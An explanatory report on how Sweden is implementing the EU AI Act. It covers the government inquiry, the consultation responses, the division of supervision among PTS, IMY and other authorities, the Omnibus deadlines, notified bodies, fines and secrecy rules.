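# How Sweden is implementing the EU AI Act: the roles of PTS, IMY and other national authorities

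## What the AI Act requires of Sweden and what the inquiry was asked to do

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (in Swedish *AI-förordningen*), is the European Union's set of rules for AI systems and models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies in Sweden directly. Enforcement is mostly left to the member states, so Sweden has to choose the authorities that supervise compliance, give them powers and decide how to punish breaches. In October 2025 a government inquiry proposed that the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) lead a group of eleven supervisory authorities and that the data protection authority (IMY) do large parts of the work. Five authorities currently hold a temporary assignment, which ends on 31 December 2026.

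### Why a directly applicable regulation needs national decisions

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in Sweden, unlike a directive, which sets goals that each member state turns into national law. Sweden may not rewrite the Act's content, so it cannot decide for itself which AI systems are high-risk. But it must decide who enforces the rules and by what procedure, because the EU relies on national authorities for most inspections and sanctions.

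Three articles of the AI Act (European Union, *Förordning om artificiell intelligens*, 2024, in Swedish) contain the main obligations. Under Article 70, each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority (both explained below). One of the market surveillance authorities must also serve as the single point of contact, the office that handles questions about the Act from the Commission, other member states and the public. Article 99 sets ceilings for fines but leaves the penalty rules to national law, including whether public authorities can be fined. Article 57 requires each state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which developers test an AI system with guidance from authorities before release. A state may set up its sandbox jointly with others.

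All of this requires legislation in Sweden. An authority needs a legal basis to fine a company, and the company needs a court to appeal to. Region Dalarna's *Svar på remiss från Finansdepartementet* (2026), a reply from one of Sweden's regional governments, supports a new national law on the grounds that supervision, penalties and secrecy all need Swedish rules.

### The basic concepts

Most duties in the AI Act fall on either the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, who uses it professionally. If a firm develops a recruitment tool and sells it to a municipality that uses it to screen applicants, the firm is the provider and the municipality is the deployer.

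Prohibited practices are the uses of AI that Article 5 bans. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk AI systems are legal, but they must meet strict requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment, creditworthiness and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. A provider can avoid the classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk of harm, but must then document that assessment and register the system. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or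 a safety component of one, and the product must pass a third-party assessment before sale. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans will often qualify.

Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems that people might mistake for a human, or whose output they might mistake for genuine material. The developer of a customer service chatbot must design it so that users learn they are dealing with a machine. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose that it is artificial.

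A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market or in use follow the Act, and acts against breaches. The term comes from product safety, where such authorities remove dangerous toys from shops. Under the Act, an authority could demand the technical documentation for a recruitment tool and order the provider to correct the tool or withdraw it.

Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they reach the market. A notified body, often a private company, carries out the assessment, and a public authority called a notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies. Under the inquiry's proposal, a Swedish certification company could apply for approval to Swedac, the national accreditation body, and then assess a manufacturer's face recognition system. Among the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside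 assessment.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus on AI

The Act takes effect in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed several of the dates. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general date of application.

| Date | What applies | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibited practices | Unchanged |
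| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for naming national authorities; rules on penalties | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including transparency duties | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
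| 2 August 2027 | National regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

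The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 tied the dates for the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The adopted regulation fixes those two dates. Its recitals list the late standards and the late establishment of national authorities as reasons for the postponement. Sweden was one of the late states because its inquiry did not propose which authorities to name until two months after the deadline for naming them.

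The postponement delays the high-risk requirements by 12 to 16 months, but it does not delay Sweden's obligation to have working authorities, and the bans and transparency duties already apply.

The Omnibus also shifted some supervision from the member states to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that works on AI. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can serve many tasks, such as a large language model) when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. It also has sole supervision of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from a company that trained its own language model, while Swedish authorities normally supervise a system that a Swedish firm builds on another company's model. National authorities still supervise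 systems in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, even when one company made both the model and the system.

This exclusive power covers providers, and covers deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group, so a Swedish employer that misuses such a chatbot still answers to a Swedish authority. A Swedish authority that suspects the provider can send a reasoned request through the single point of contact, and the AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act.

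Other amendments change what authorities must supervise. A component that only serves convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI has become a duty to take measures that support such knowledge. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission will instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules. The inquiry had proposed making the Work Environment Authority responsible for AI in machinery under the AI Act, so the government will have to revisit at least that part of the proposal.

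### The inquiry and its guiding principle

Large Swedish reforms usually begin with an inquiry. The government sets the terms of reference in a committee directive, which is unrelated to EU directives, and an investigator works out proposals with a small staff. The report then appears in the series *Statens offentliga utredningar* (SOU).

On 19 September 2024, the Swedish government (Regeringen) adopted directive 2024:83, *Trygg och tillförlitlig användning av AI* (2024), which tasked a special investigator with reviewing what national adaptations the AI Act requires. According to the OECD's *The Swedish Government's appointed inquiry* (2025), the investigator was to propose a structure for market surveillance, governance and enforcement, map any other needs and draft the necessary legislation. The law firm Setterwalls' *A brief update on Sweden’s adaptations to the AI Act* (2025) also lists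 making proposals on sanctions and analysing what regulatory sandboxes would need.

The inquiry handed its report, SOU 2025:101, to Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, on 6 October 2025. It had three secretaries, five specialists, 18 experts and just under ten months of working time, according to the slides from the handover, Slottner's *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* (2025).

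The specialists and experts came from three ministries, a range of public authorities and SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions. PTS, IMY, the financial supervisor Finansinspektionen and the Equality Ombudsman (DO) took part. No companies, trade unions or civil society organisations were represented, and only four of the eleven proposed market surveillance authorities were. The others, including the Medical Products Agency and the Work Environment Authority, could not comment formally until the consultation.

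The principle behind the drafting was "only necessary regulation" (*endast nödvändig reglering*). Where the AI Act already settles a question, Swedish law should stay silent, and where the Act requires a national rule, Sweden should add that rule and little more. The resulting package has four parts:

- a new supplementary act (*kompletteringslagen*) with powers, penalties and procedure, for parliament to adopt
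- a new ordinance with more detailed rules, for the government to adopt
- additions to the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act
- consequential changes to the law on accreditation and technical control.

The secrecy rules matter more in Sweden than they might elsewhere because documents held by a Swedish authority are public unless the law makes an exception. Supervision under the AI Act can involve training data and source code, and a company would be unlikely to bring an unreleased product into a sandbox if its competitors could then request the files.

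The inquiry planned for the whole package to take effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. It did not fully follow its principle, because it chose to make public authorities subject to fines even though the Act lets member states exempt them.

### The consultation

An inquiry's proposals are not yet government policy. The responsible ministry first sends them out for consultation (*remiss*) and invites selected authorities and organisations to comment in writing. Government agencies that are invited must reply, other invitees may choose whether to, and anyone else can also comment. The government publishes the replies and takes them into account when it drafts a bill for parliament.

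The Ministry of Finance (Finansdepartementet) opened this consultation on 11 November 2025 with *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2025). The recipients include AI Sweden, Amazon, AstraZeneca, small municipalities such as Borgholm, and the children's rights organisation Bris. The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus eight days later, so the organisations had to comment on a Swedish proposal while the EU rules it was based on were changing.

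The technology industry's trade association, TechSverige, was pleased. Its *A sigh of relief for new AI rules?* argues that Sweden should go no further than the Act requires, because special Swedish requirements would burden companies and create differences within the internal market. The association backs PTS as the lead authority and supports sanctions against public bodies, arguing that equal treatment of public and private actors builds trust. It asks the government for enough resources for PTS, good access to the sandbox for smaller companies, close collaboration between the authorities and minimum implementation in all supplementary rules.

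The internal market argument for minimum implementation is weaker than it looks, because the requirements on AI systems are already the same across the EU, whatever Sweden does. Minimum implementation mostly affects how severely the state can respond to breaches. SKR, whose members could face fines, agrees with the inquiry that reprimands and fines should be possible only for the breaches listed in Article 99(3)–(5). A deployer that skips the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 would then risk neither a reprimand nor a fine.

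Organisations that speak for people affected by AI decisions wanted more. Funktionsrätt Sverige (2026), which brings together 54 disability federations with about 400,000 members, asks for a right to damages, stronger supervision by DO and the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, accessibility rules and a national AI council. It also objects that civil society was largely missing from the consultation list. Its call for a right to damages conflicts directly with industry's position. TechSverige welcomed the Commission's withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was under way at about the time of the inquiry's report, because the proposal would have obliged companies to hand over sensitive information. Without such EU rules, people harmed by AI systems depend more on national law, and a supplementary act limited to what the AI Act requires would not fill the gap.

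KLYS (2026), which represents almost 30,000 artists and writers, wants clearer recognition of copyright in the training of AI models. The supplementary act can do little about this because the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models.

Some criticism came from bodies that otherwise accept the proposals. The Swedish Bar Association (Sveriges advokatsamfund) has few objections but points out that the inquiry did not examine what happens when a market surveillance authority inspects an AI system containing information covered by lawyer–client secrecy. This could happen to a law firm that uses AI to search its case files. In *Remiss av SOU 2025:101, betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), the National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) supports having one coordinating authority but asks for clearer steering of how the market surveillance authorities should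 coordinate, and for a later evaluation of whether the model works.

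## Which authority supervises which AI systems

An AI system's purpose mostly determines which Swedish authority supervises it. The inquiry proposed eleven market surveillance authorities, and Slottner's handover slides list their areas. Regeringen's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026), which sets out the temporary assignment, names only four: PTS, IMY, Finansinspektionen and the Medical Products Agency (Läkemedelsverket). The fifth authority in the assignment, Swedac, deals only with certification bodies.

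| Area | Inquiry's proposal (October 2025) | Temporary assignment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses (Annex III)** | | |
| Biometrics (point 1) | IMY | IMY |
| Critical infrastructure (2) | PTS | PTS |
| Education (3) | PTS | PTS |
| Employment (4) | PTS | PTS |
| Public benefits and services (5a) | PTS | PTS |
| Credit scoring (5b) | Finansinspektionen, IMY | Finansinspektionen within its remit, otherwise IMY |
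| Life and health insurance pricing (5c) | Finansinspektionen | Finansinspektionen |
| Emergency calls and triage (5d) | PTS | PTS |
| Law enforcement (6), migration (7), justice and elections (8) | IMY | IMY |
| **Regulated products (Annex I)** | | |
| Medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics | Läkemedelsverket | Läkemedelsverket |
| Radio equipment | PTS, Electrical Safety Board | PTS |
| Machinery, pressure equipment | Work Environment Authority | None |
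| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Work Environment Authority, Electrical Safety Board | None |
| Personal protective equipment | Work Environment Authority, Consumer Agency | None |
| Toys | Consumer Agency, Chemicals Agency, Electrical Safety Board | None |
| Gas appliances | Electrical Safety Board, MSB | None |
| Lifts, cableways | Boverket | None |
| Recreational craft | Transport Agency | None |
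| **General rules and tasks** | | |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Mainly IMY, with PTS and Finansinspektionen | PTS and Finansinspektionen in their Annex III areas, IMY elsewhere |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Mainly PTS, with IMY | PTS, except that IMY has emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | PTS | None |
| Single point of contact | PTS | PTS |
| Coordinating authority | PTS | None |

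The assignment and the inquiry divide supervision in the same way for every area of Annex III. They differ on products, because the assignment leaves out seven of the inquiry's eleven authorities: the Work Environment Authority, the Electrical Safety Board, the Chemicals Agency, the Consumer Agency (Konsumentverket), the Transport Agency, the building authority Boverket and the civil contingencies agency MSB. Some guides incorrectly count nine authorities in all.

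The assignment also omits two general tasks. No authority is currently responsible for checking compliance with Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI. This has little practical effect, since breaching Article 4 could not lead to a reprimand or a fine under the inquiry's proposal. The lack of a coordinator matters more. PTS is the single point of contact, but the assignment does not make it responsible for ensuring that the other authorities act consistently.

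### Five cases

An AI system that a bank uses to score private customers' creditworthiness is high-risk under point 5(b), and Finansinspektionen supervises the bank's use of it. If the bank buys the system from a software firm that Finansinspektionen does not supervise, the wording of the assignment seems to place the firm under IMY as provider, while the bank stays under Finansinspektionen as deployer.

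If a retailer offers its own instalment plans and Finansinspektionen does not supervise it, IMY checks its credit model. The model must meet the same requirements as a bank's.

PTS supervises a municipality's use of an AI system to rank applicants to its schools. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen (JO) could also look into it. According to JO's *Yttrande över betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), the government has notified JO as one of Sweden's authorities under Article 77, which gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation about high-risk systems.

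**Police biometrics.** IMY supervises police use of face recognition on stored footage to identify suspects, because both the technology and the purpose fall within its remit. Real-time use in public places is prohibited unless national law allows an exception. The government proposed such a law in *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), which it sent to the Council on Legislation, the body that reviews drafts before they reach parliament. The law would take effect on 1 May 2026 and let the police and the Security Service use real-time face recognition to search for certain crime victims and for people suspected or convicted of serious crimes, normally with permission from a prosecutor or court. IMY would supervise this use, and the AI Act requires the police to notify it each time.

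A manufacturer might use AI to detect whether a lift's doors can close safely. Boverket would supervise that system under the inquiry's proposal, but no authority does under the temporary assignment. This gap has little effect for now, because the high-risk requirements for such products do not apply yet and the ordinary safety rules for lifts already do.

### The employment service's tool

Data protection law often covers the same systems as the AI Act. In November 2026, for example, IMY announced a review of an AI tool at the public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reports that the legal basis is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. IMY is therefore acting as data protection authority, not in its new role under the AI Act.

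Caseworkers use the tool when deciding whether a jobseeker should join Rusta och matcha, a programme for the long-term unemployed and others who need more support. The tool profiles people by characteristics such as country of birth, disability, sex, age and education. IMY opened the review after tips and press reports. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that the tool is inaccurate, that jobseekers do not learn that it has profiled them, and that lawyers at the service had resigned in protest. IMY has not yet ruled on any of this.

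The review covers five questions:

- whether the use of the tool is lawful
- whether it is necessary
- how the tool works
- whether it amounts to automated decision-making
- whether jobseekers have been told how the service uses their data.

Six people from IMY were to begin with a full-day meeting at the service on 24 November. According to Wallenrud (2026), in *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, IMY also planned a live demonstration and, in the following weeks, online interviews with caseworkers. The interviews are directly relevant to whether decisions are automated. Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, describes the tool as an aid for caseworkers, but if they routinely follow its result, the human decision may be a formality.

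Under the AI Act, PTS would supervise the same tool. The tool probably falls under public benefits and services (point 5a), or possibly under employment (point 4), and PTS is responsible for both. The provider could not use the exemption from high-risk classification for systems that pose little risk, because it excludes Annex III systems that profile people. But the high-risk requirements do not apply yet, and because a public authority already uses the tool, they may not apply to it until August 2030. Until then, the GDPR is the main basis for supervising the tool.

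Once both laws apply, IMY would ask whether the service may process a jobseeker's country of birth for this purpose, and PTS would ask whether the provider had examined the data for bias and designed the tool for human oversight. Both would need to find out how much caseworkers rely on the result, so the service could face two investigations of the same facts. The service has not objected to this arrangement and has endorsed the inquiry's proposals in full (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2026).

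### Why the inquiry chose PTS and a shared model

The AI Act itself determines much of which authority supervises which systems. An authority that already checks a product under EU safety law should normally check the AI in it too, which Konsumentverket's *Remissyttrande* (2026) describes as the main rule in Article 74(3). Similarly, financial supervisors should normally supervise AI at the firms they oversee. For AI in policing, migration and the courts, the supervisor must be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. This left Sweden to choose supervisors for critical infrastructure, education, employment, public benefits, emergency calls, some biometrics and the general rules in Articles 4, 5 and 50.

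The inquiry gave most of these to PTS. Advokatsamfundet (2026), the Bar Association, describes the model as balancing central coordination by PTS with the expertise of authorities that already supervise each sector. The case for PTS rests largely on its experience. PTS's *Remissvar Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026) cites the agency's market surveillance work and its coordinating tasks under other EU laws. The reply adds that the coming merger of Digg, the agency for digital government, into PTS will bring much of the state's digital regulation and expertise into one agency.

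As coordinator, PTS would lead a group of all the market surveillance authorities, handle most contact with the public and give general guidance. It would also represent Sweden on the European AI Board, where member states discuss how to apply the Act. Smaller authorities would depend on its technical help. Konsumentverket has never dealt with a product that contains AI, and it expects that it will sometimes be difficult even to tell whether a toy contains AI, because a supplier who wants to avoid the requirements has no reason to disclose it.

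### Does PTS know enough about the sectors?

The objections to PTS concern the areas where the inquiry was free to choose the authority. Akavia's *Remissvar gällande Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), from a union with 145,000 members, accepts that PTS has the technical skills but finds that it lacks established expertise in fundamental rights, equal treatment and working life. The union wants the authority for employment AI to know about personal data, impact assessments and automated decisions, a description that closely fits IMY. Naturvetarna's *Remissvar avseende betänkandet ”Anpassningar till AI-förordningen”* (2026), from another union, goes further and rejects giving supervision of employment AI to any authority without knowledge of the sector.

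PTS's priorities give the unions some reason for concern. In its reply, PTS says it is especially important at the start to promote innovation and guide small and medium-sized companies. This guidance may well prevent mistakes, but it is aimed at companies, and a job applicant rejected by a biased system needs an authority that investigates.

Läkemedelsverket warns in its *Yttrande över remissen Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* that the Swedish approach starts mainly from risks to privacy and personal data, so systems that affect health and safety may get too little attention. The division of responsibilities only partly supports this concern, since PTS, which is not a privacy authority, has more of the Annex III areas outside policing and justice than IMY does.

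Läkemedelsverket has a stronger example in software that decides which emergency patients need care first. This software falls under point 5(d), which the inquiry gave to PTS. PTS could ask a specialised authority for help under the general duty of Swedish authorities to assist one another. But such software is often a medical device, which Läkemedelsverket already supervises. The agency considers ad hoc assistance a poor fit for products that require medical and regulatory expertise. It asks for responsibility for medical systems under points 1(b), 5(a) and 5(d), including health information systems that are not formally medical devices. The government did not make this change in the temporary assignment.

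### Who decides what is prohibited?

IMY supports its new tasks but wants sole responsibility for the bans in Article 5. In its *Yttrande över Anpassningar till AI-förordningen (SOU 2025:101)* (2026), IMY argues that sharing this responsibility with PTS and Finansinspektionen could prevent a uniform view of which systems are prohibited, and that the bans are very closely related to its existing data protection work.

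Under the temporary assignment, different authorities could rule on the same ban. Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which people suffer unjustified treatment because of a score based on their behaviour or personal characteristics. PTS would decide whether a benefits agency's use of such a score was illegal, Finansinspektionen would decide for a health insurer's pricing, and IMY would decide for a landlord. The ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and education, which are PTS areas, so PTS would normally interpret that ban even though IMY supervises emotion recognition elsewhere.

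Making IMY solely responsible for the bans would also have a drawback. An employer with a suspect recruitment tool would deal with IMY on whether the tool is banned and with PTS on whether it meets the high-risk requirements, although the two questions often depend on the same facts. Still, IMY has the better argument for the period before December 2027, because the bans apply during that time and the requirements for Annex III systems do not. The government nevertheless kept the shared arrangement in June 2026, about three months after IMY's reply.

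IMY's responsibility for law enforcement AI depends on what counts as a "law enforcement authority" under Article 3(45). IMY understands the inquiry to have read the term narrowly, in line with section 2 of Sweden's Criminal Data Act. It agrees with that reading and wants the coming legislation to make it explicit. A wider reading might include, for example, an agency that looks for fraud among benefit claims, and supervision of that agency's systems could then move from PTS to IMY.

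### Too many authorities?

Advokatsamfundet accepts that Sweden needs several authorities but doubts that the proposed coordination is enough. It gives the example of a diagnostic AI system built into a hospital's critical IT infrastructure, where Läkemedelsverket could penalise the company over product safety and PTS over the infrastructure. The example is a little strained, because point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, and a diagnostic tool is rarely one. Emergency triage software that is also a medical device illustrates the overlap better.

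The association proposes that a company that has received guidance or a decision from one authority should be able to rely on it when dealing with the others. It also proposes that legislators consider making one authority's assessment of a technical aspect of an AI system binding on the other authorities in the same case. Without such a rule, the association argues, coordination depends on administrative routines and the company has no legal guarantee. Binding assessments would make supervision more predictable, but the other authorities would have to follow an assessment even if it was wrong, so companies and affected individuals would need a way to challenge it.

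Kommerskollegium's call for clearer steering addresses the same weakness. Without such steering, each authority could decide how much coordination is necessary. This matters more under the temporary assignment, which has no coordinating authority. The agency also asks for common limits on fees, since the inquiry's proposals would let authorities charge for several services and a company's costs could otherwise depend on its sector.

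IMY may have to assess certain biometric systems before police, migration or asylum authorities use them, and then supervise the same systems afterwards. Advokatsamfundet fears that this could cast doubt on IMY's objectivity and make companies less open during the assessment. Sweden has limited room to avoid combining these roles, because the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to carry out the assessment. IMY could reduce the risk by assigning the two tasks to separate units.

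### Secrecy between authorities

The shared model works only if the authorities can exchange confidential information, and PTS warns that Swedish secrecy law could prevent this. Secrecy applies between authorities as well as towards the public, so an authority needs a legal exception to pass a protected document to another authority.

The dispute concerns chapter 15, section 1a of the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act, which protects certain information that authorities obtain through EU cooperation. The inquiry concluded that the section would in principle not apply to the AI Act because of the wording of that act's confidentiality article, Article 78. PTS is less certain. The section's wording does not rule out applying it to the AI Act, and in at least one case an administrative court of appeal applied it even though the EU law in question had no clear secrecy rule.

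If the section does apply, it removes the usual exceptions for sharing information between authorities. The inquiry's proposed ordinance would oblige authorities to give one another information, but that duty could not override the secrecy. PTS could then rely only on an exception that allows disclosure when the authority holding the information needs to disclose it for its own work, not when the receiving authority needs it.

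If an authority in another member state warned PTS, as the single point of contact, about a credit scoring product, Finansinspektionen or IMY would have to investigate, but PTS might lack the legal right to forward the details. PTS also coordinates the Swedish authorities under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and it reports that it has been unable to pass on information to other competent authorities because doing so would have breached the law's duty of confidentiality. This experience suggests that Sweden should not rely on the remaining exception to cover such warnings, even though forwarding them could be seen as part of a contact point's own work.

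Another obstacle can be that the receiving authority often has no secrecy rule to protect the information, especially when it concerns coordination rather than a particular supervisory case. The inquiry proposed neither a rule to transfer the secrecy along with the information in such situations nor a new exception for coordination. PTS asks the government to consider whether the existing secrecy legislation is sufficient. An explicit exception for coordination under the AI Act, together with a rule that transfers the secrecy to the recipient, would address both obstacles.

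## Certification bodies, penalties and the regulatory sandbox

Market surveillance mostly happens after an AI system has reached the market. Before that, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Some providers can do this themselves, while others need a notified body to do it.

### Who checks a system before release

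In the text of the AI Act on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, Article 43 sets out who assesses which high-risk system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, all areas except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, when the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body |
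| Annex I products | A notified body, unless the product law lets manufacturers opt out by following standards that also cover the AI requirements |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. Common specifications are the Commission's substitute when suitable standards are missing.

A firm that sells recruitment software assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. A firm that sells emotion recognition software can do the same only if it has followed standards or specifications that cover the requirements. If neither exists by December 2027, when the requirements start to apply, every new biometric system in Annex III will need an outside assessment.

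A notified body assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can demand access to training and test data and run its own tests. Its certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in Annex I products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

IMY acts as the certification body, instead of a private body, for biometric systems that police, migration or asylum authorities will use. The Act does not give IMY this role whenever a public body develops a high-risk system for its own use, although Region Dalarna understands the role to be that broad.

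### How a certification body gets approval

A Swedish company that wants to become a notified body first applies to Swedac for accreditation, a formal recognition of competence, using the form *Ansökan om ackreditering i anmälningssyfte* (2025). On the form, the company lists the EU laws, assessment procedures and product groups it wants to cover. Swedac then checks whether the company has the necessary expertise and is independent of the businesses it will assess.

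If the company passes, Swedac designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object when the notification is based on accreditation, and two months when it is based on other evidence. The company may start work if nobody objects.

Läkemedelsverket designates and notifies the bodies that assess AI in medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics. Setterwalls notes that this matches the agency's existing responsibilities for those products. The government gave both authorities these roles in the temporary assignment.

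Swedac supports the inquiry's proposal, which would change how it deals with notified bodies. The agency says in its consultation reply to Finansdepartementet that it does not currently issue orders to these bodies. If doubts arise about a body's competence, Swedac investigates as the accreditation body and can withdraw the accreditation, after which the notification also lapses. Under the proposal, Swedac could also issue orders backed by conditional fines, reprimand a notified body or fine it. The agency expects that it may need more resources for this.

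Timing is a more serious problem. The Act's requirements for notified bodies are very general, so Swedac usually needs standards and more detailed EU rules before it can judge whether a body is competent. In Swedac's experience, these tend to appear when the legislation takes effect or later. Manufacturers need the bodies well before then, because an assessment takes time and may reveal that the product has to change. Europeiska kommissionen's *Digital omnibusförordning om AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the Omnibus, describes delays in designating assessment bodies across the EU.

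Swedish law allows the government to prescribe a way of judging certification bodies' competence other than accreditation. Swedac wants to keep this option in case accreditation proves too slow, but Sweden has no such rules in any field, and drafting them could take time.

Sweden had no notifying authority for the AI Act before 4 June 2026, so it could not have notified a certification body until then. Neither the June decision nor Swedac's reply names a Swedish candidate. Swedish providers may use a notified body in another member state, so a domestic shortage matters less as long as those bodies have capacity.

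### From inspection to fine

The supplementary act would give market surveillance authorities the powers in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which applies to many kinds of products. An authority can demand documents, make unannounced inspections and buy a product under a false identity to test it. The AI Act adds access to the provider's training, validation and test data. An authority can also demand source code, but only if other tests and audits have proved insufficient and it needs the code to assess compliance. *Remissvar* (2026), from the Electrical Safety Board (Elsäkerhetsverket), identifies no further powers that the agency would need for its proposed task.

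The Swedish Work Environment Authority's (Arbetsmiljöverket) *Remiss av utredningen Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026) describes how a case would normally proceed. The authority requests material from the company, decides whether the system is deficient and orders the company to correct any faults. It then records the faults and its decision in a database shared by EU market surveillance authorities. It considers a fine only after these steps.

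An order can carry a conditional fine (*vite*), which the company pays only if it fails to comply. An ordinary fine (*sanktionsavgift*) punishes a breach that has already happened. The authority could also issue a reprimand (*anmärkning*), a formal finding that someone has broken the rules.

Arbetsmiljöverket opposes reprimands because they would have no legal effect and would only repeat what the authority had already established. Region Dalarna sees them as a useful step before a fine when the breach is minor. Arbetsmiljöverket's objection is convincing when the authority has already recorded the fault in an order. But if the breach has ended, the authority may have nothing left to order, and a reprimand would be the only formal response short of a fine.

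Article 99 of the Act sets three ceilings for fines on companies, each given as a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The table shows the ceilings for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion and a small company with €4 million.

| Breach | Ceiling in the Act | Large firm | Small firm |
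|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140 million | €280,000 |
| Listed duties of providers, deployers, notified bodies and others, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €120,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €40,000 |

For the large firm that breaks a ban, 7 percent of turnover is four times the fixed sum. Without the special rule for smaller companies, the small firm's maximum fine for the same breach would be €35 million, almost nine times its turnover. The inquiry proposed no minimum fine, so an authority could go well below these maximums.

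The draft law ties the list of punishable breaches to the AI Act's original wording. Sveriges advokatsamfund accepts this technique, which prevents an EU amendment from changing Swedish penalties automatically. But the original wording lacks the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material that the EU added in the Omnibus. Unless the government updates the reference, Swedish authorities could not use the supplementary act to fine anyone for breaking those bans.

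Companies and public bodies could appeal an authority's decision to an administrative court. They would need leave to appeal to take the case on to the administrative court of appeal. According to Region Dalarna, the proposals would also let one authority appeal another's decision, and in exceptional cases a court would decide on a fine from the start. Notified bodies' decisions could also be appealed, so a manufacturer could challenge the refusal of a certificate.

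### Fines against public authorities

The inquiry proposed that public authorities face conditional fines, reprimands and ordinary fines in the same way as companies. The maximum fine would depend on the type of breach, though Slottner's handover slides give no amounts in kronor. The courts' judicial work would be exempt, which protects their independence, but a court could still be fined over its use of AI in administrative work such as recruitment.

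SKR's *Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026) asks the government to drop these fines. The association considers them unnecessary because data protection and cybersecurity law already allow penalties for much of the same activity. Public bodies also answer to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, and their officials can face prosecution for misconduct. SKR adds that the inquiry acknowledged going further than the AI Act requires. The association also fears that the risk of fines will discourage municipalities and regions from using AI.

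Region Dalarna, a member of SKR, accepts the fines on the principle that nobody is above the law. It recognises that taxpayers would ultimately pay them and wants authorities to focus on guidance at first. It also plans to write contracts that let it recover a fine from the supplier if the supplier's product breaks the rules.

The legal overlap SKR describes is incomplete. Data protection law covers the personal data in a benefits system, but it would not necessarily punish an agency for failing to follow the provider's instructions or monitor how the system works. The Ombudsmen can criticise such failures but cannot fine the agency. Public bodies are the main users of AI in several Annex III areas, including law enforcement, migration and public benefits, so exempting them would remove fines for some of the uses that affect individuals most.

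### Two years or five?

Under the draft, an authority could impose a fine only if it had given the party an opportunity to comment within two years of the breach. The inquiry took this limit from Sweden's Cybersecurity Act. IMY wants five years, because an authority does not always learn of a breach soon after it happens.

Arbetsmiljöverket also asks for five years, because market surveillance often concerns products that have been on sale for several years before a case begins. The agency therefore expects a strict time limit to rule out fines in most cases.

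PTS asks the government to reconsider the time limit but does not propose a length. It argues that breaches may surface late because high-risk AI systems are difficult to test, especially when used as safety components in complex cases. PTS also notes that the limit is five years in many related areas, such as radio equipment, and that the inquiry's own draft applies five years to some fines by referring to the Product Safety Act.

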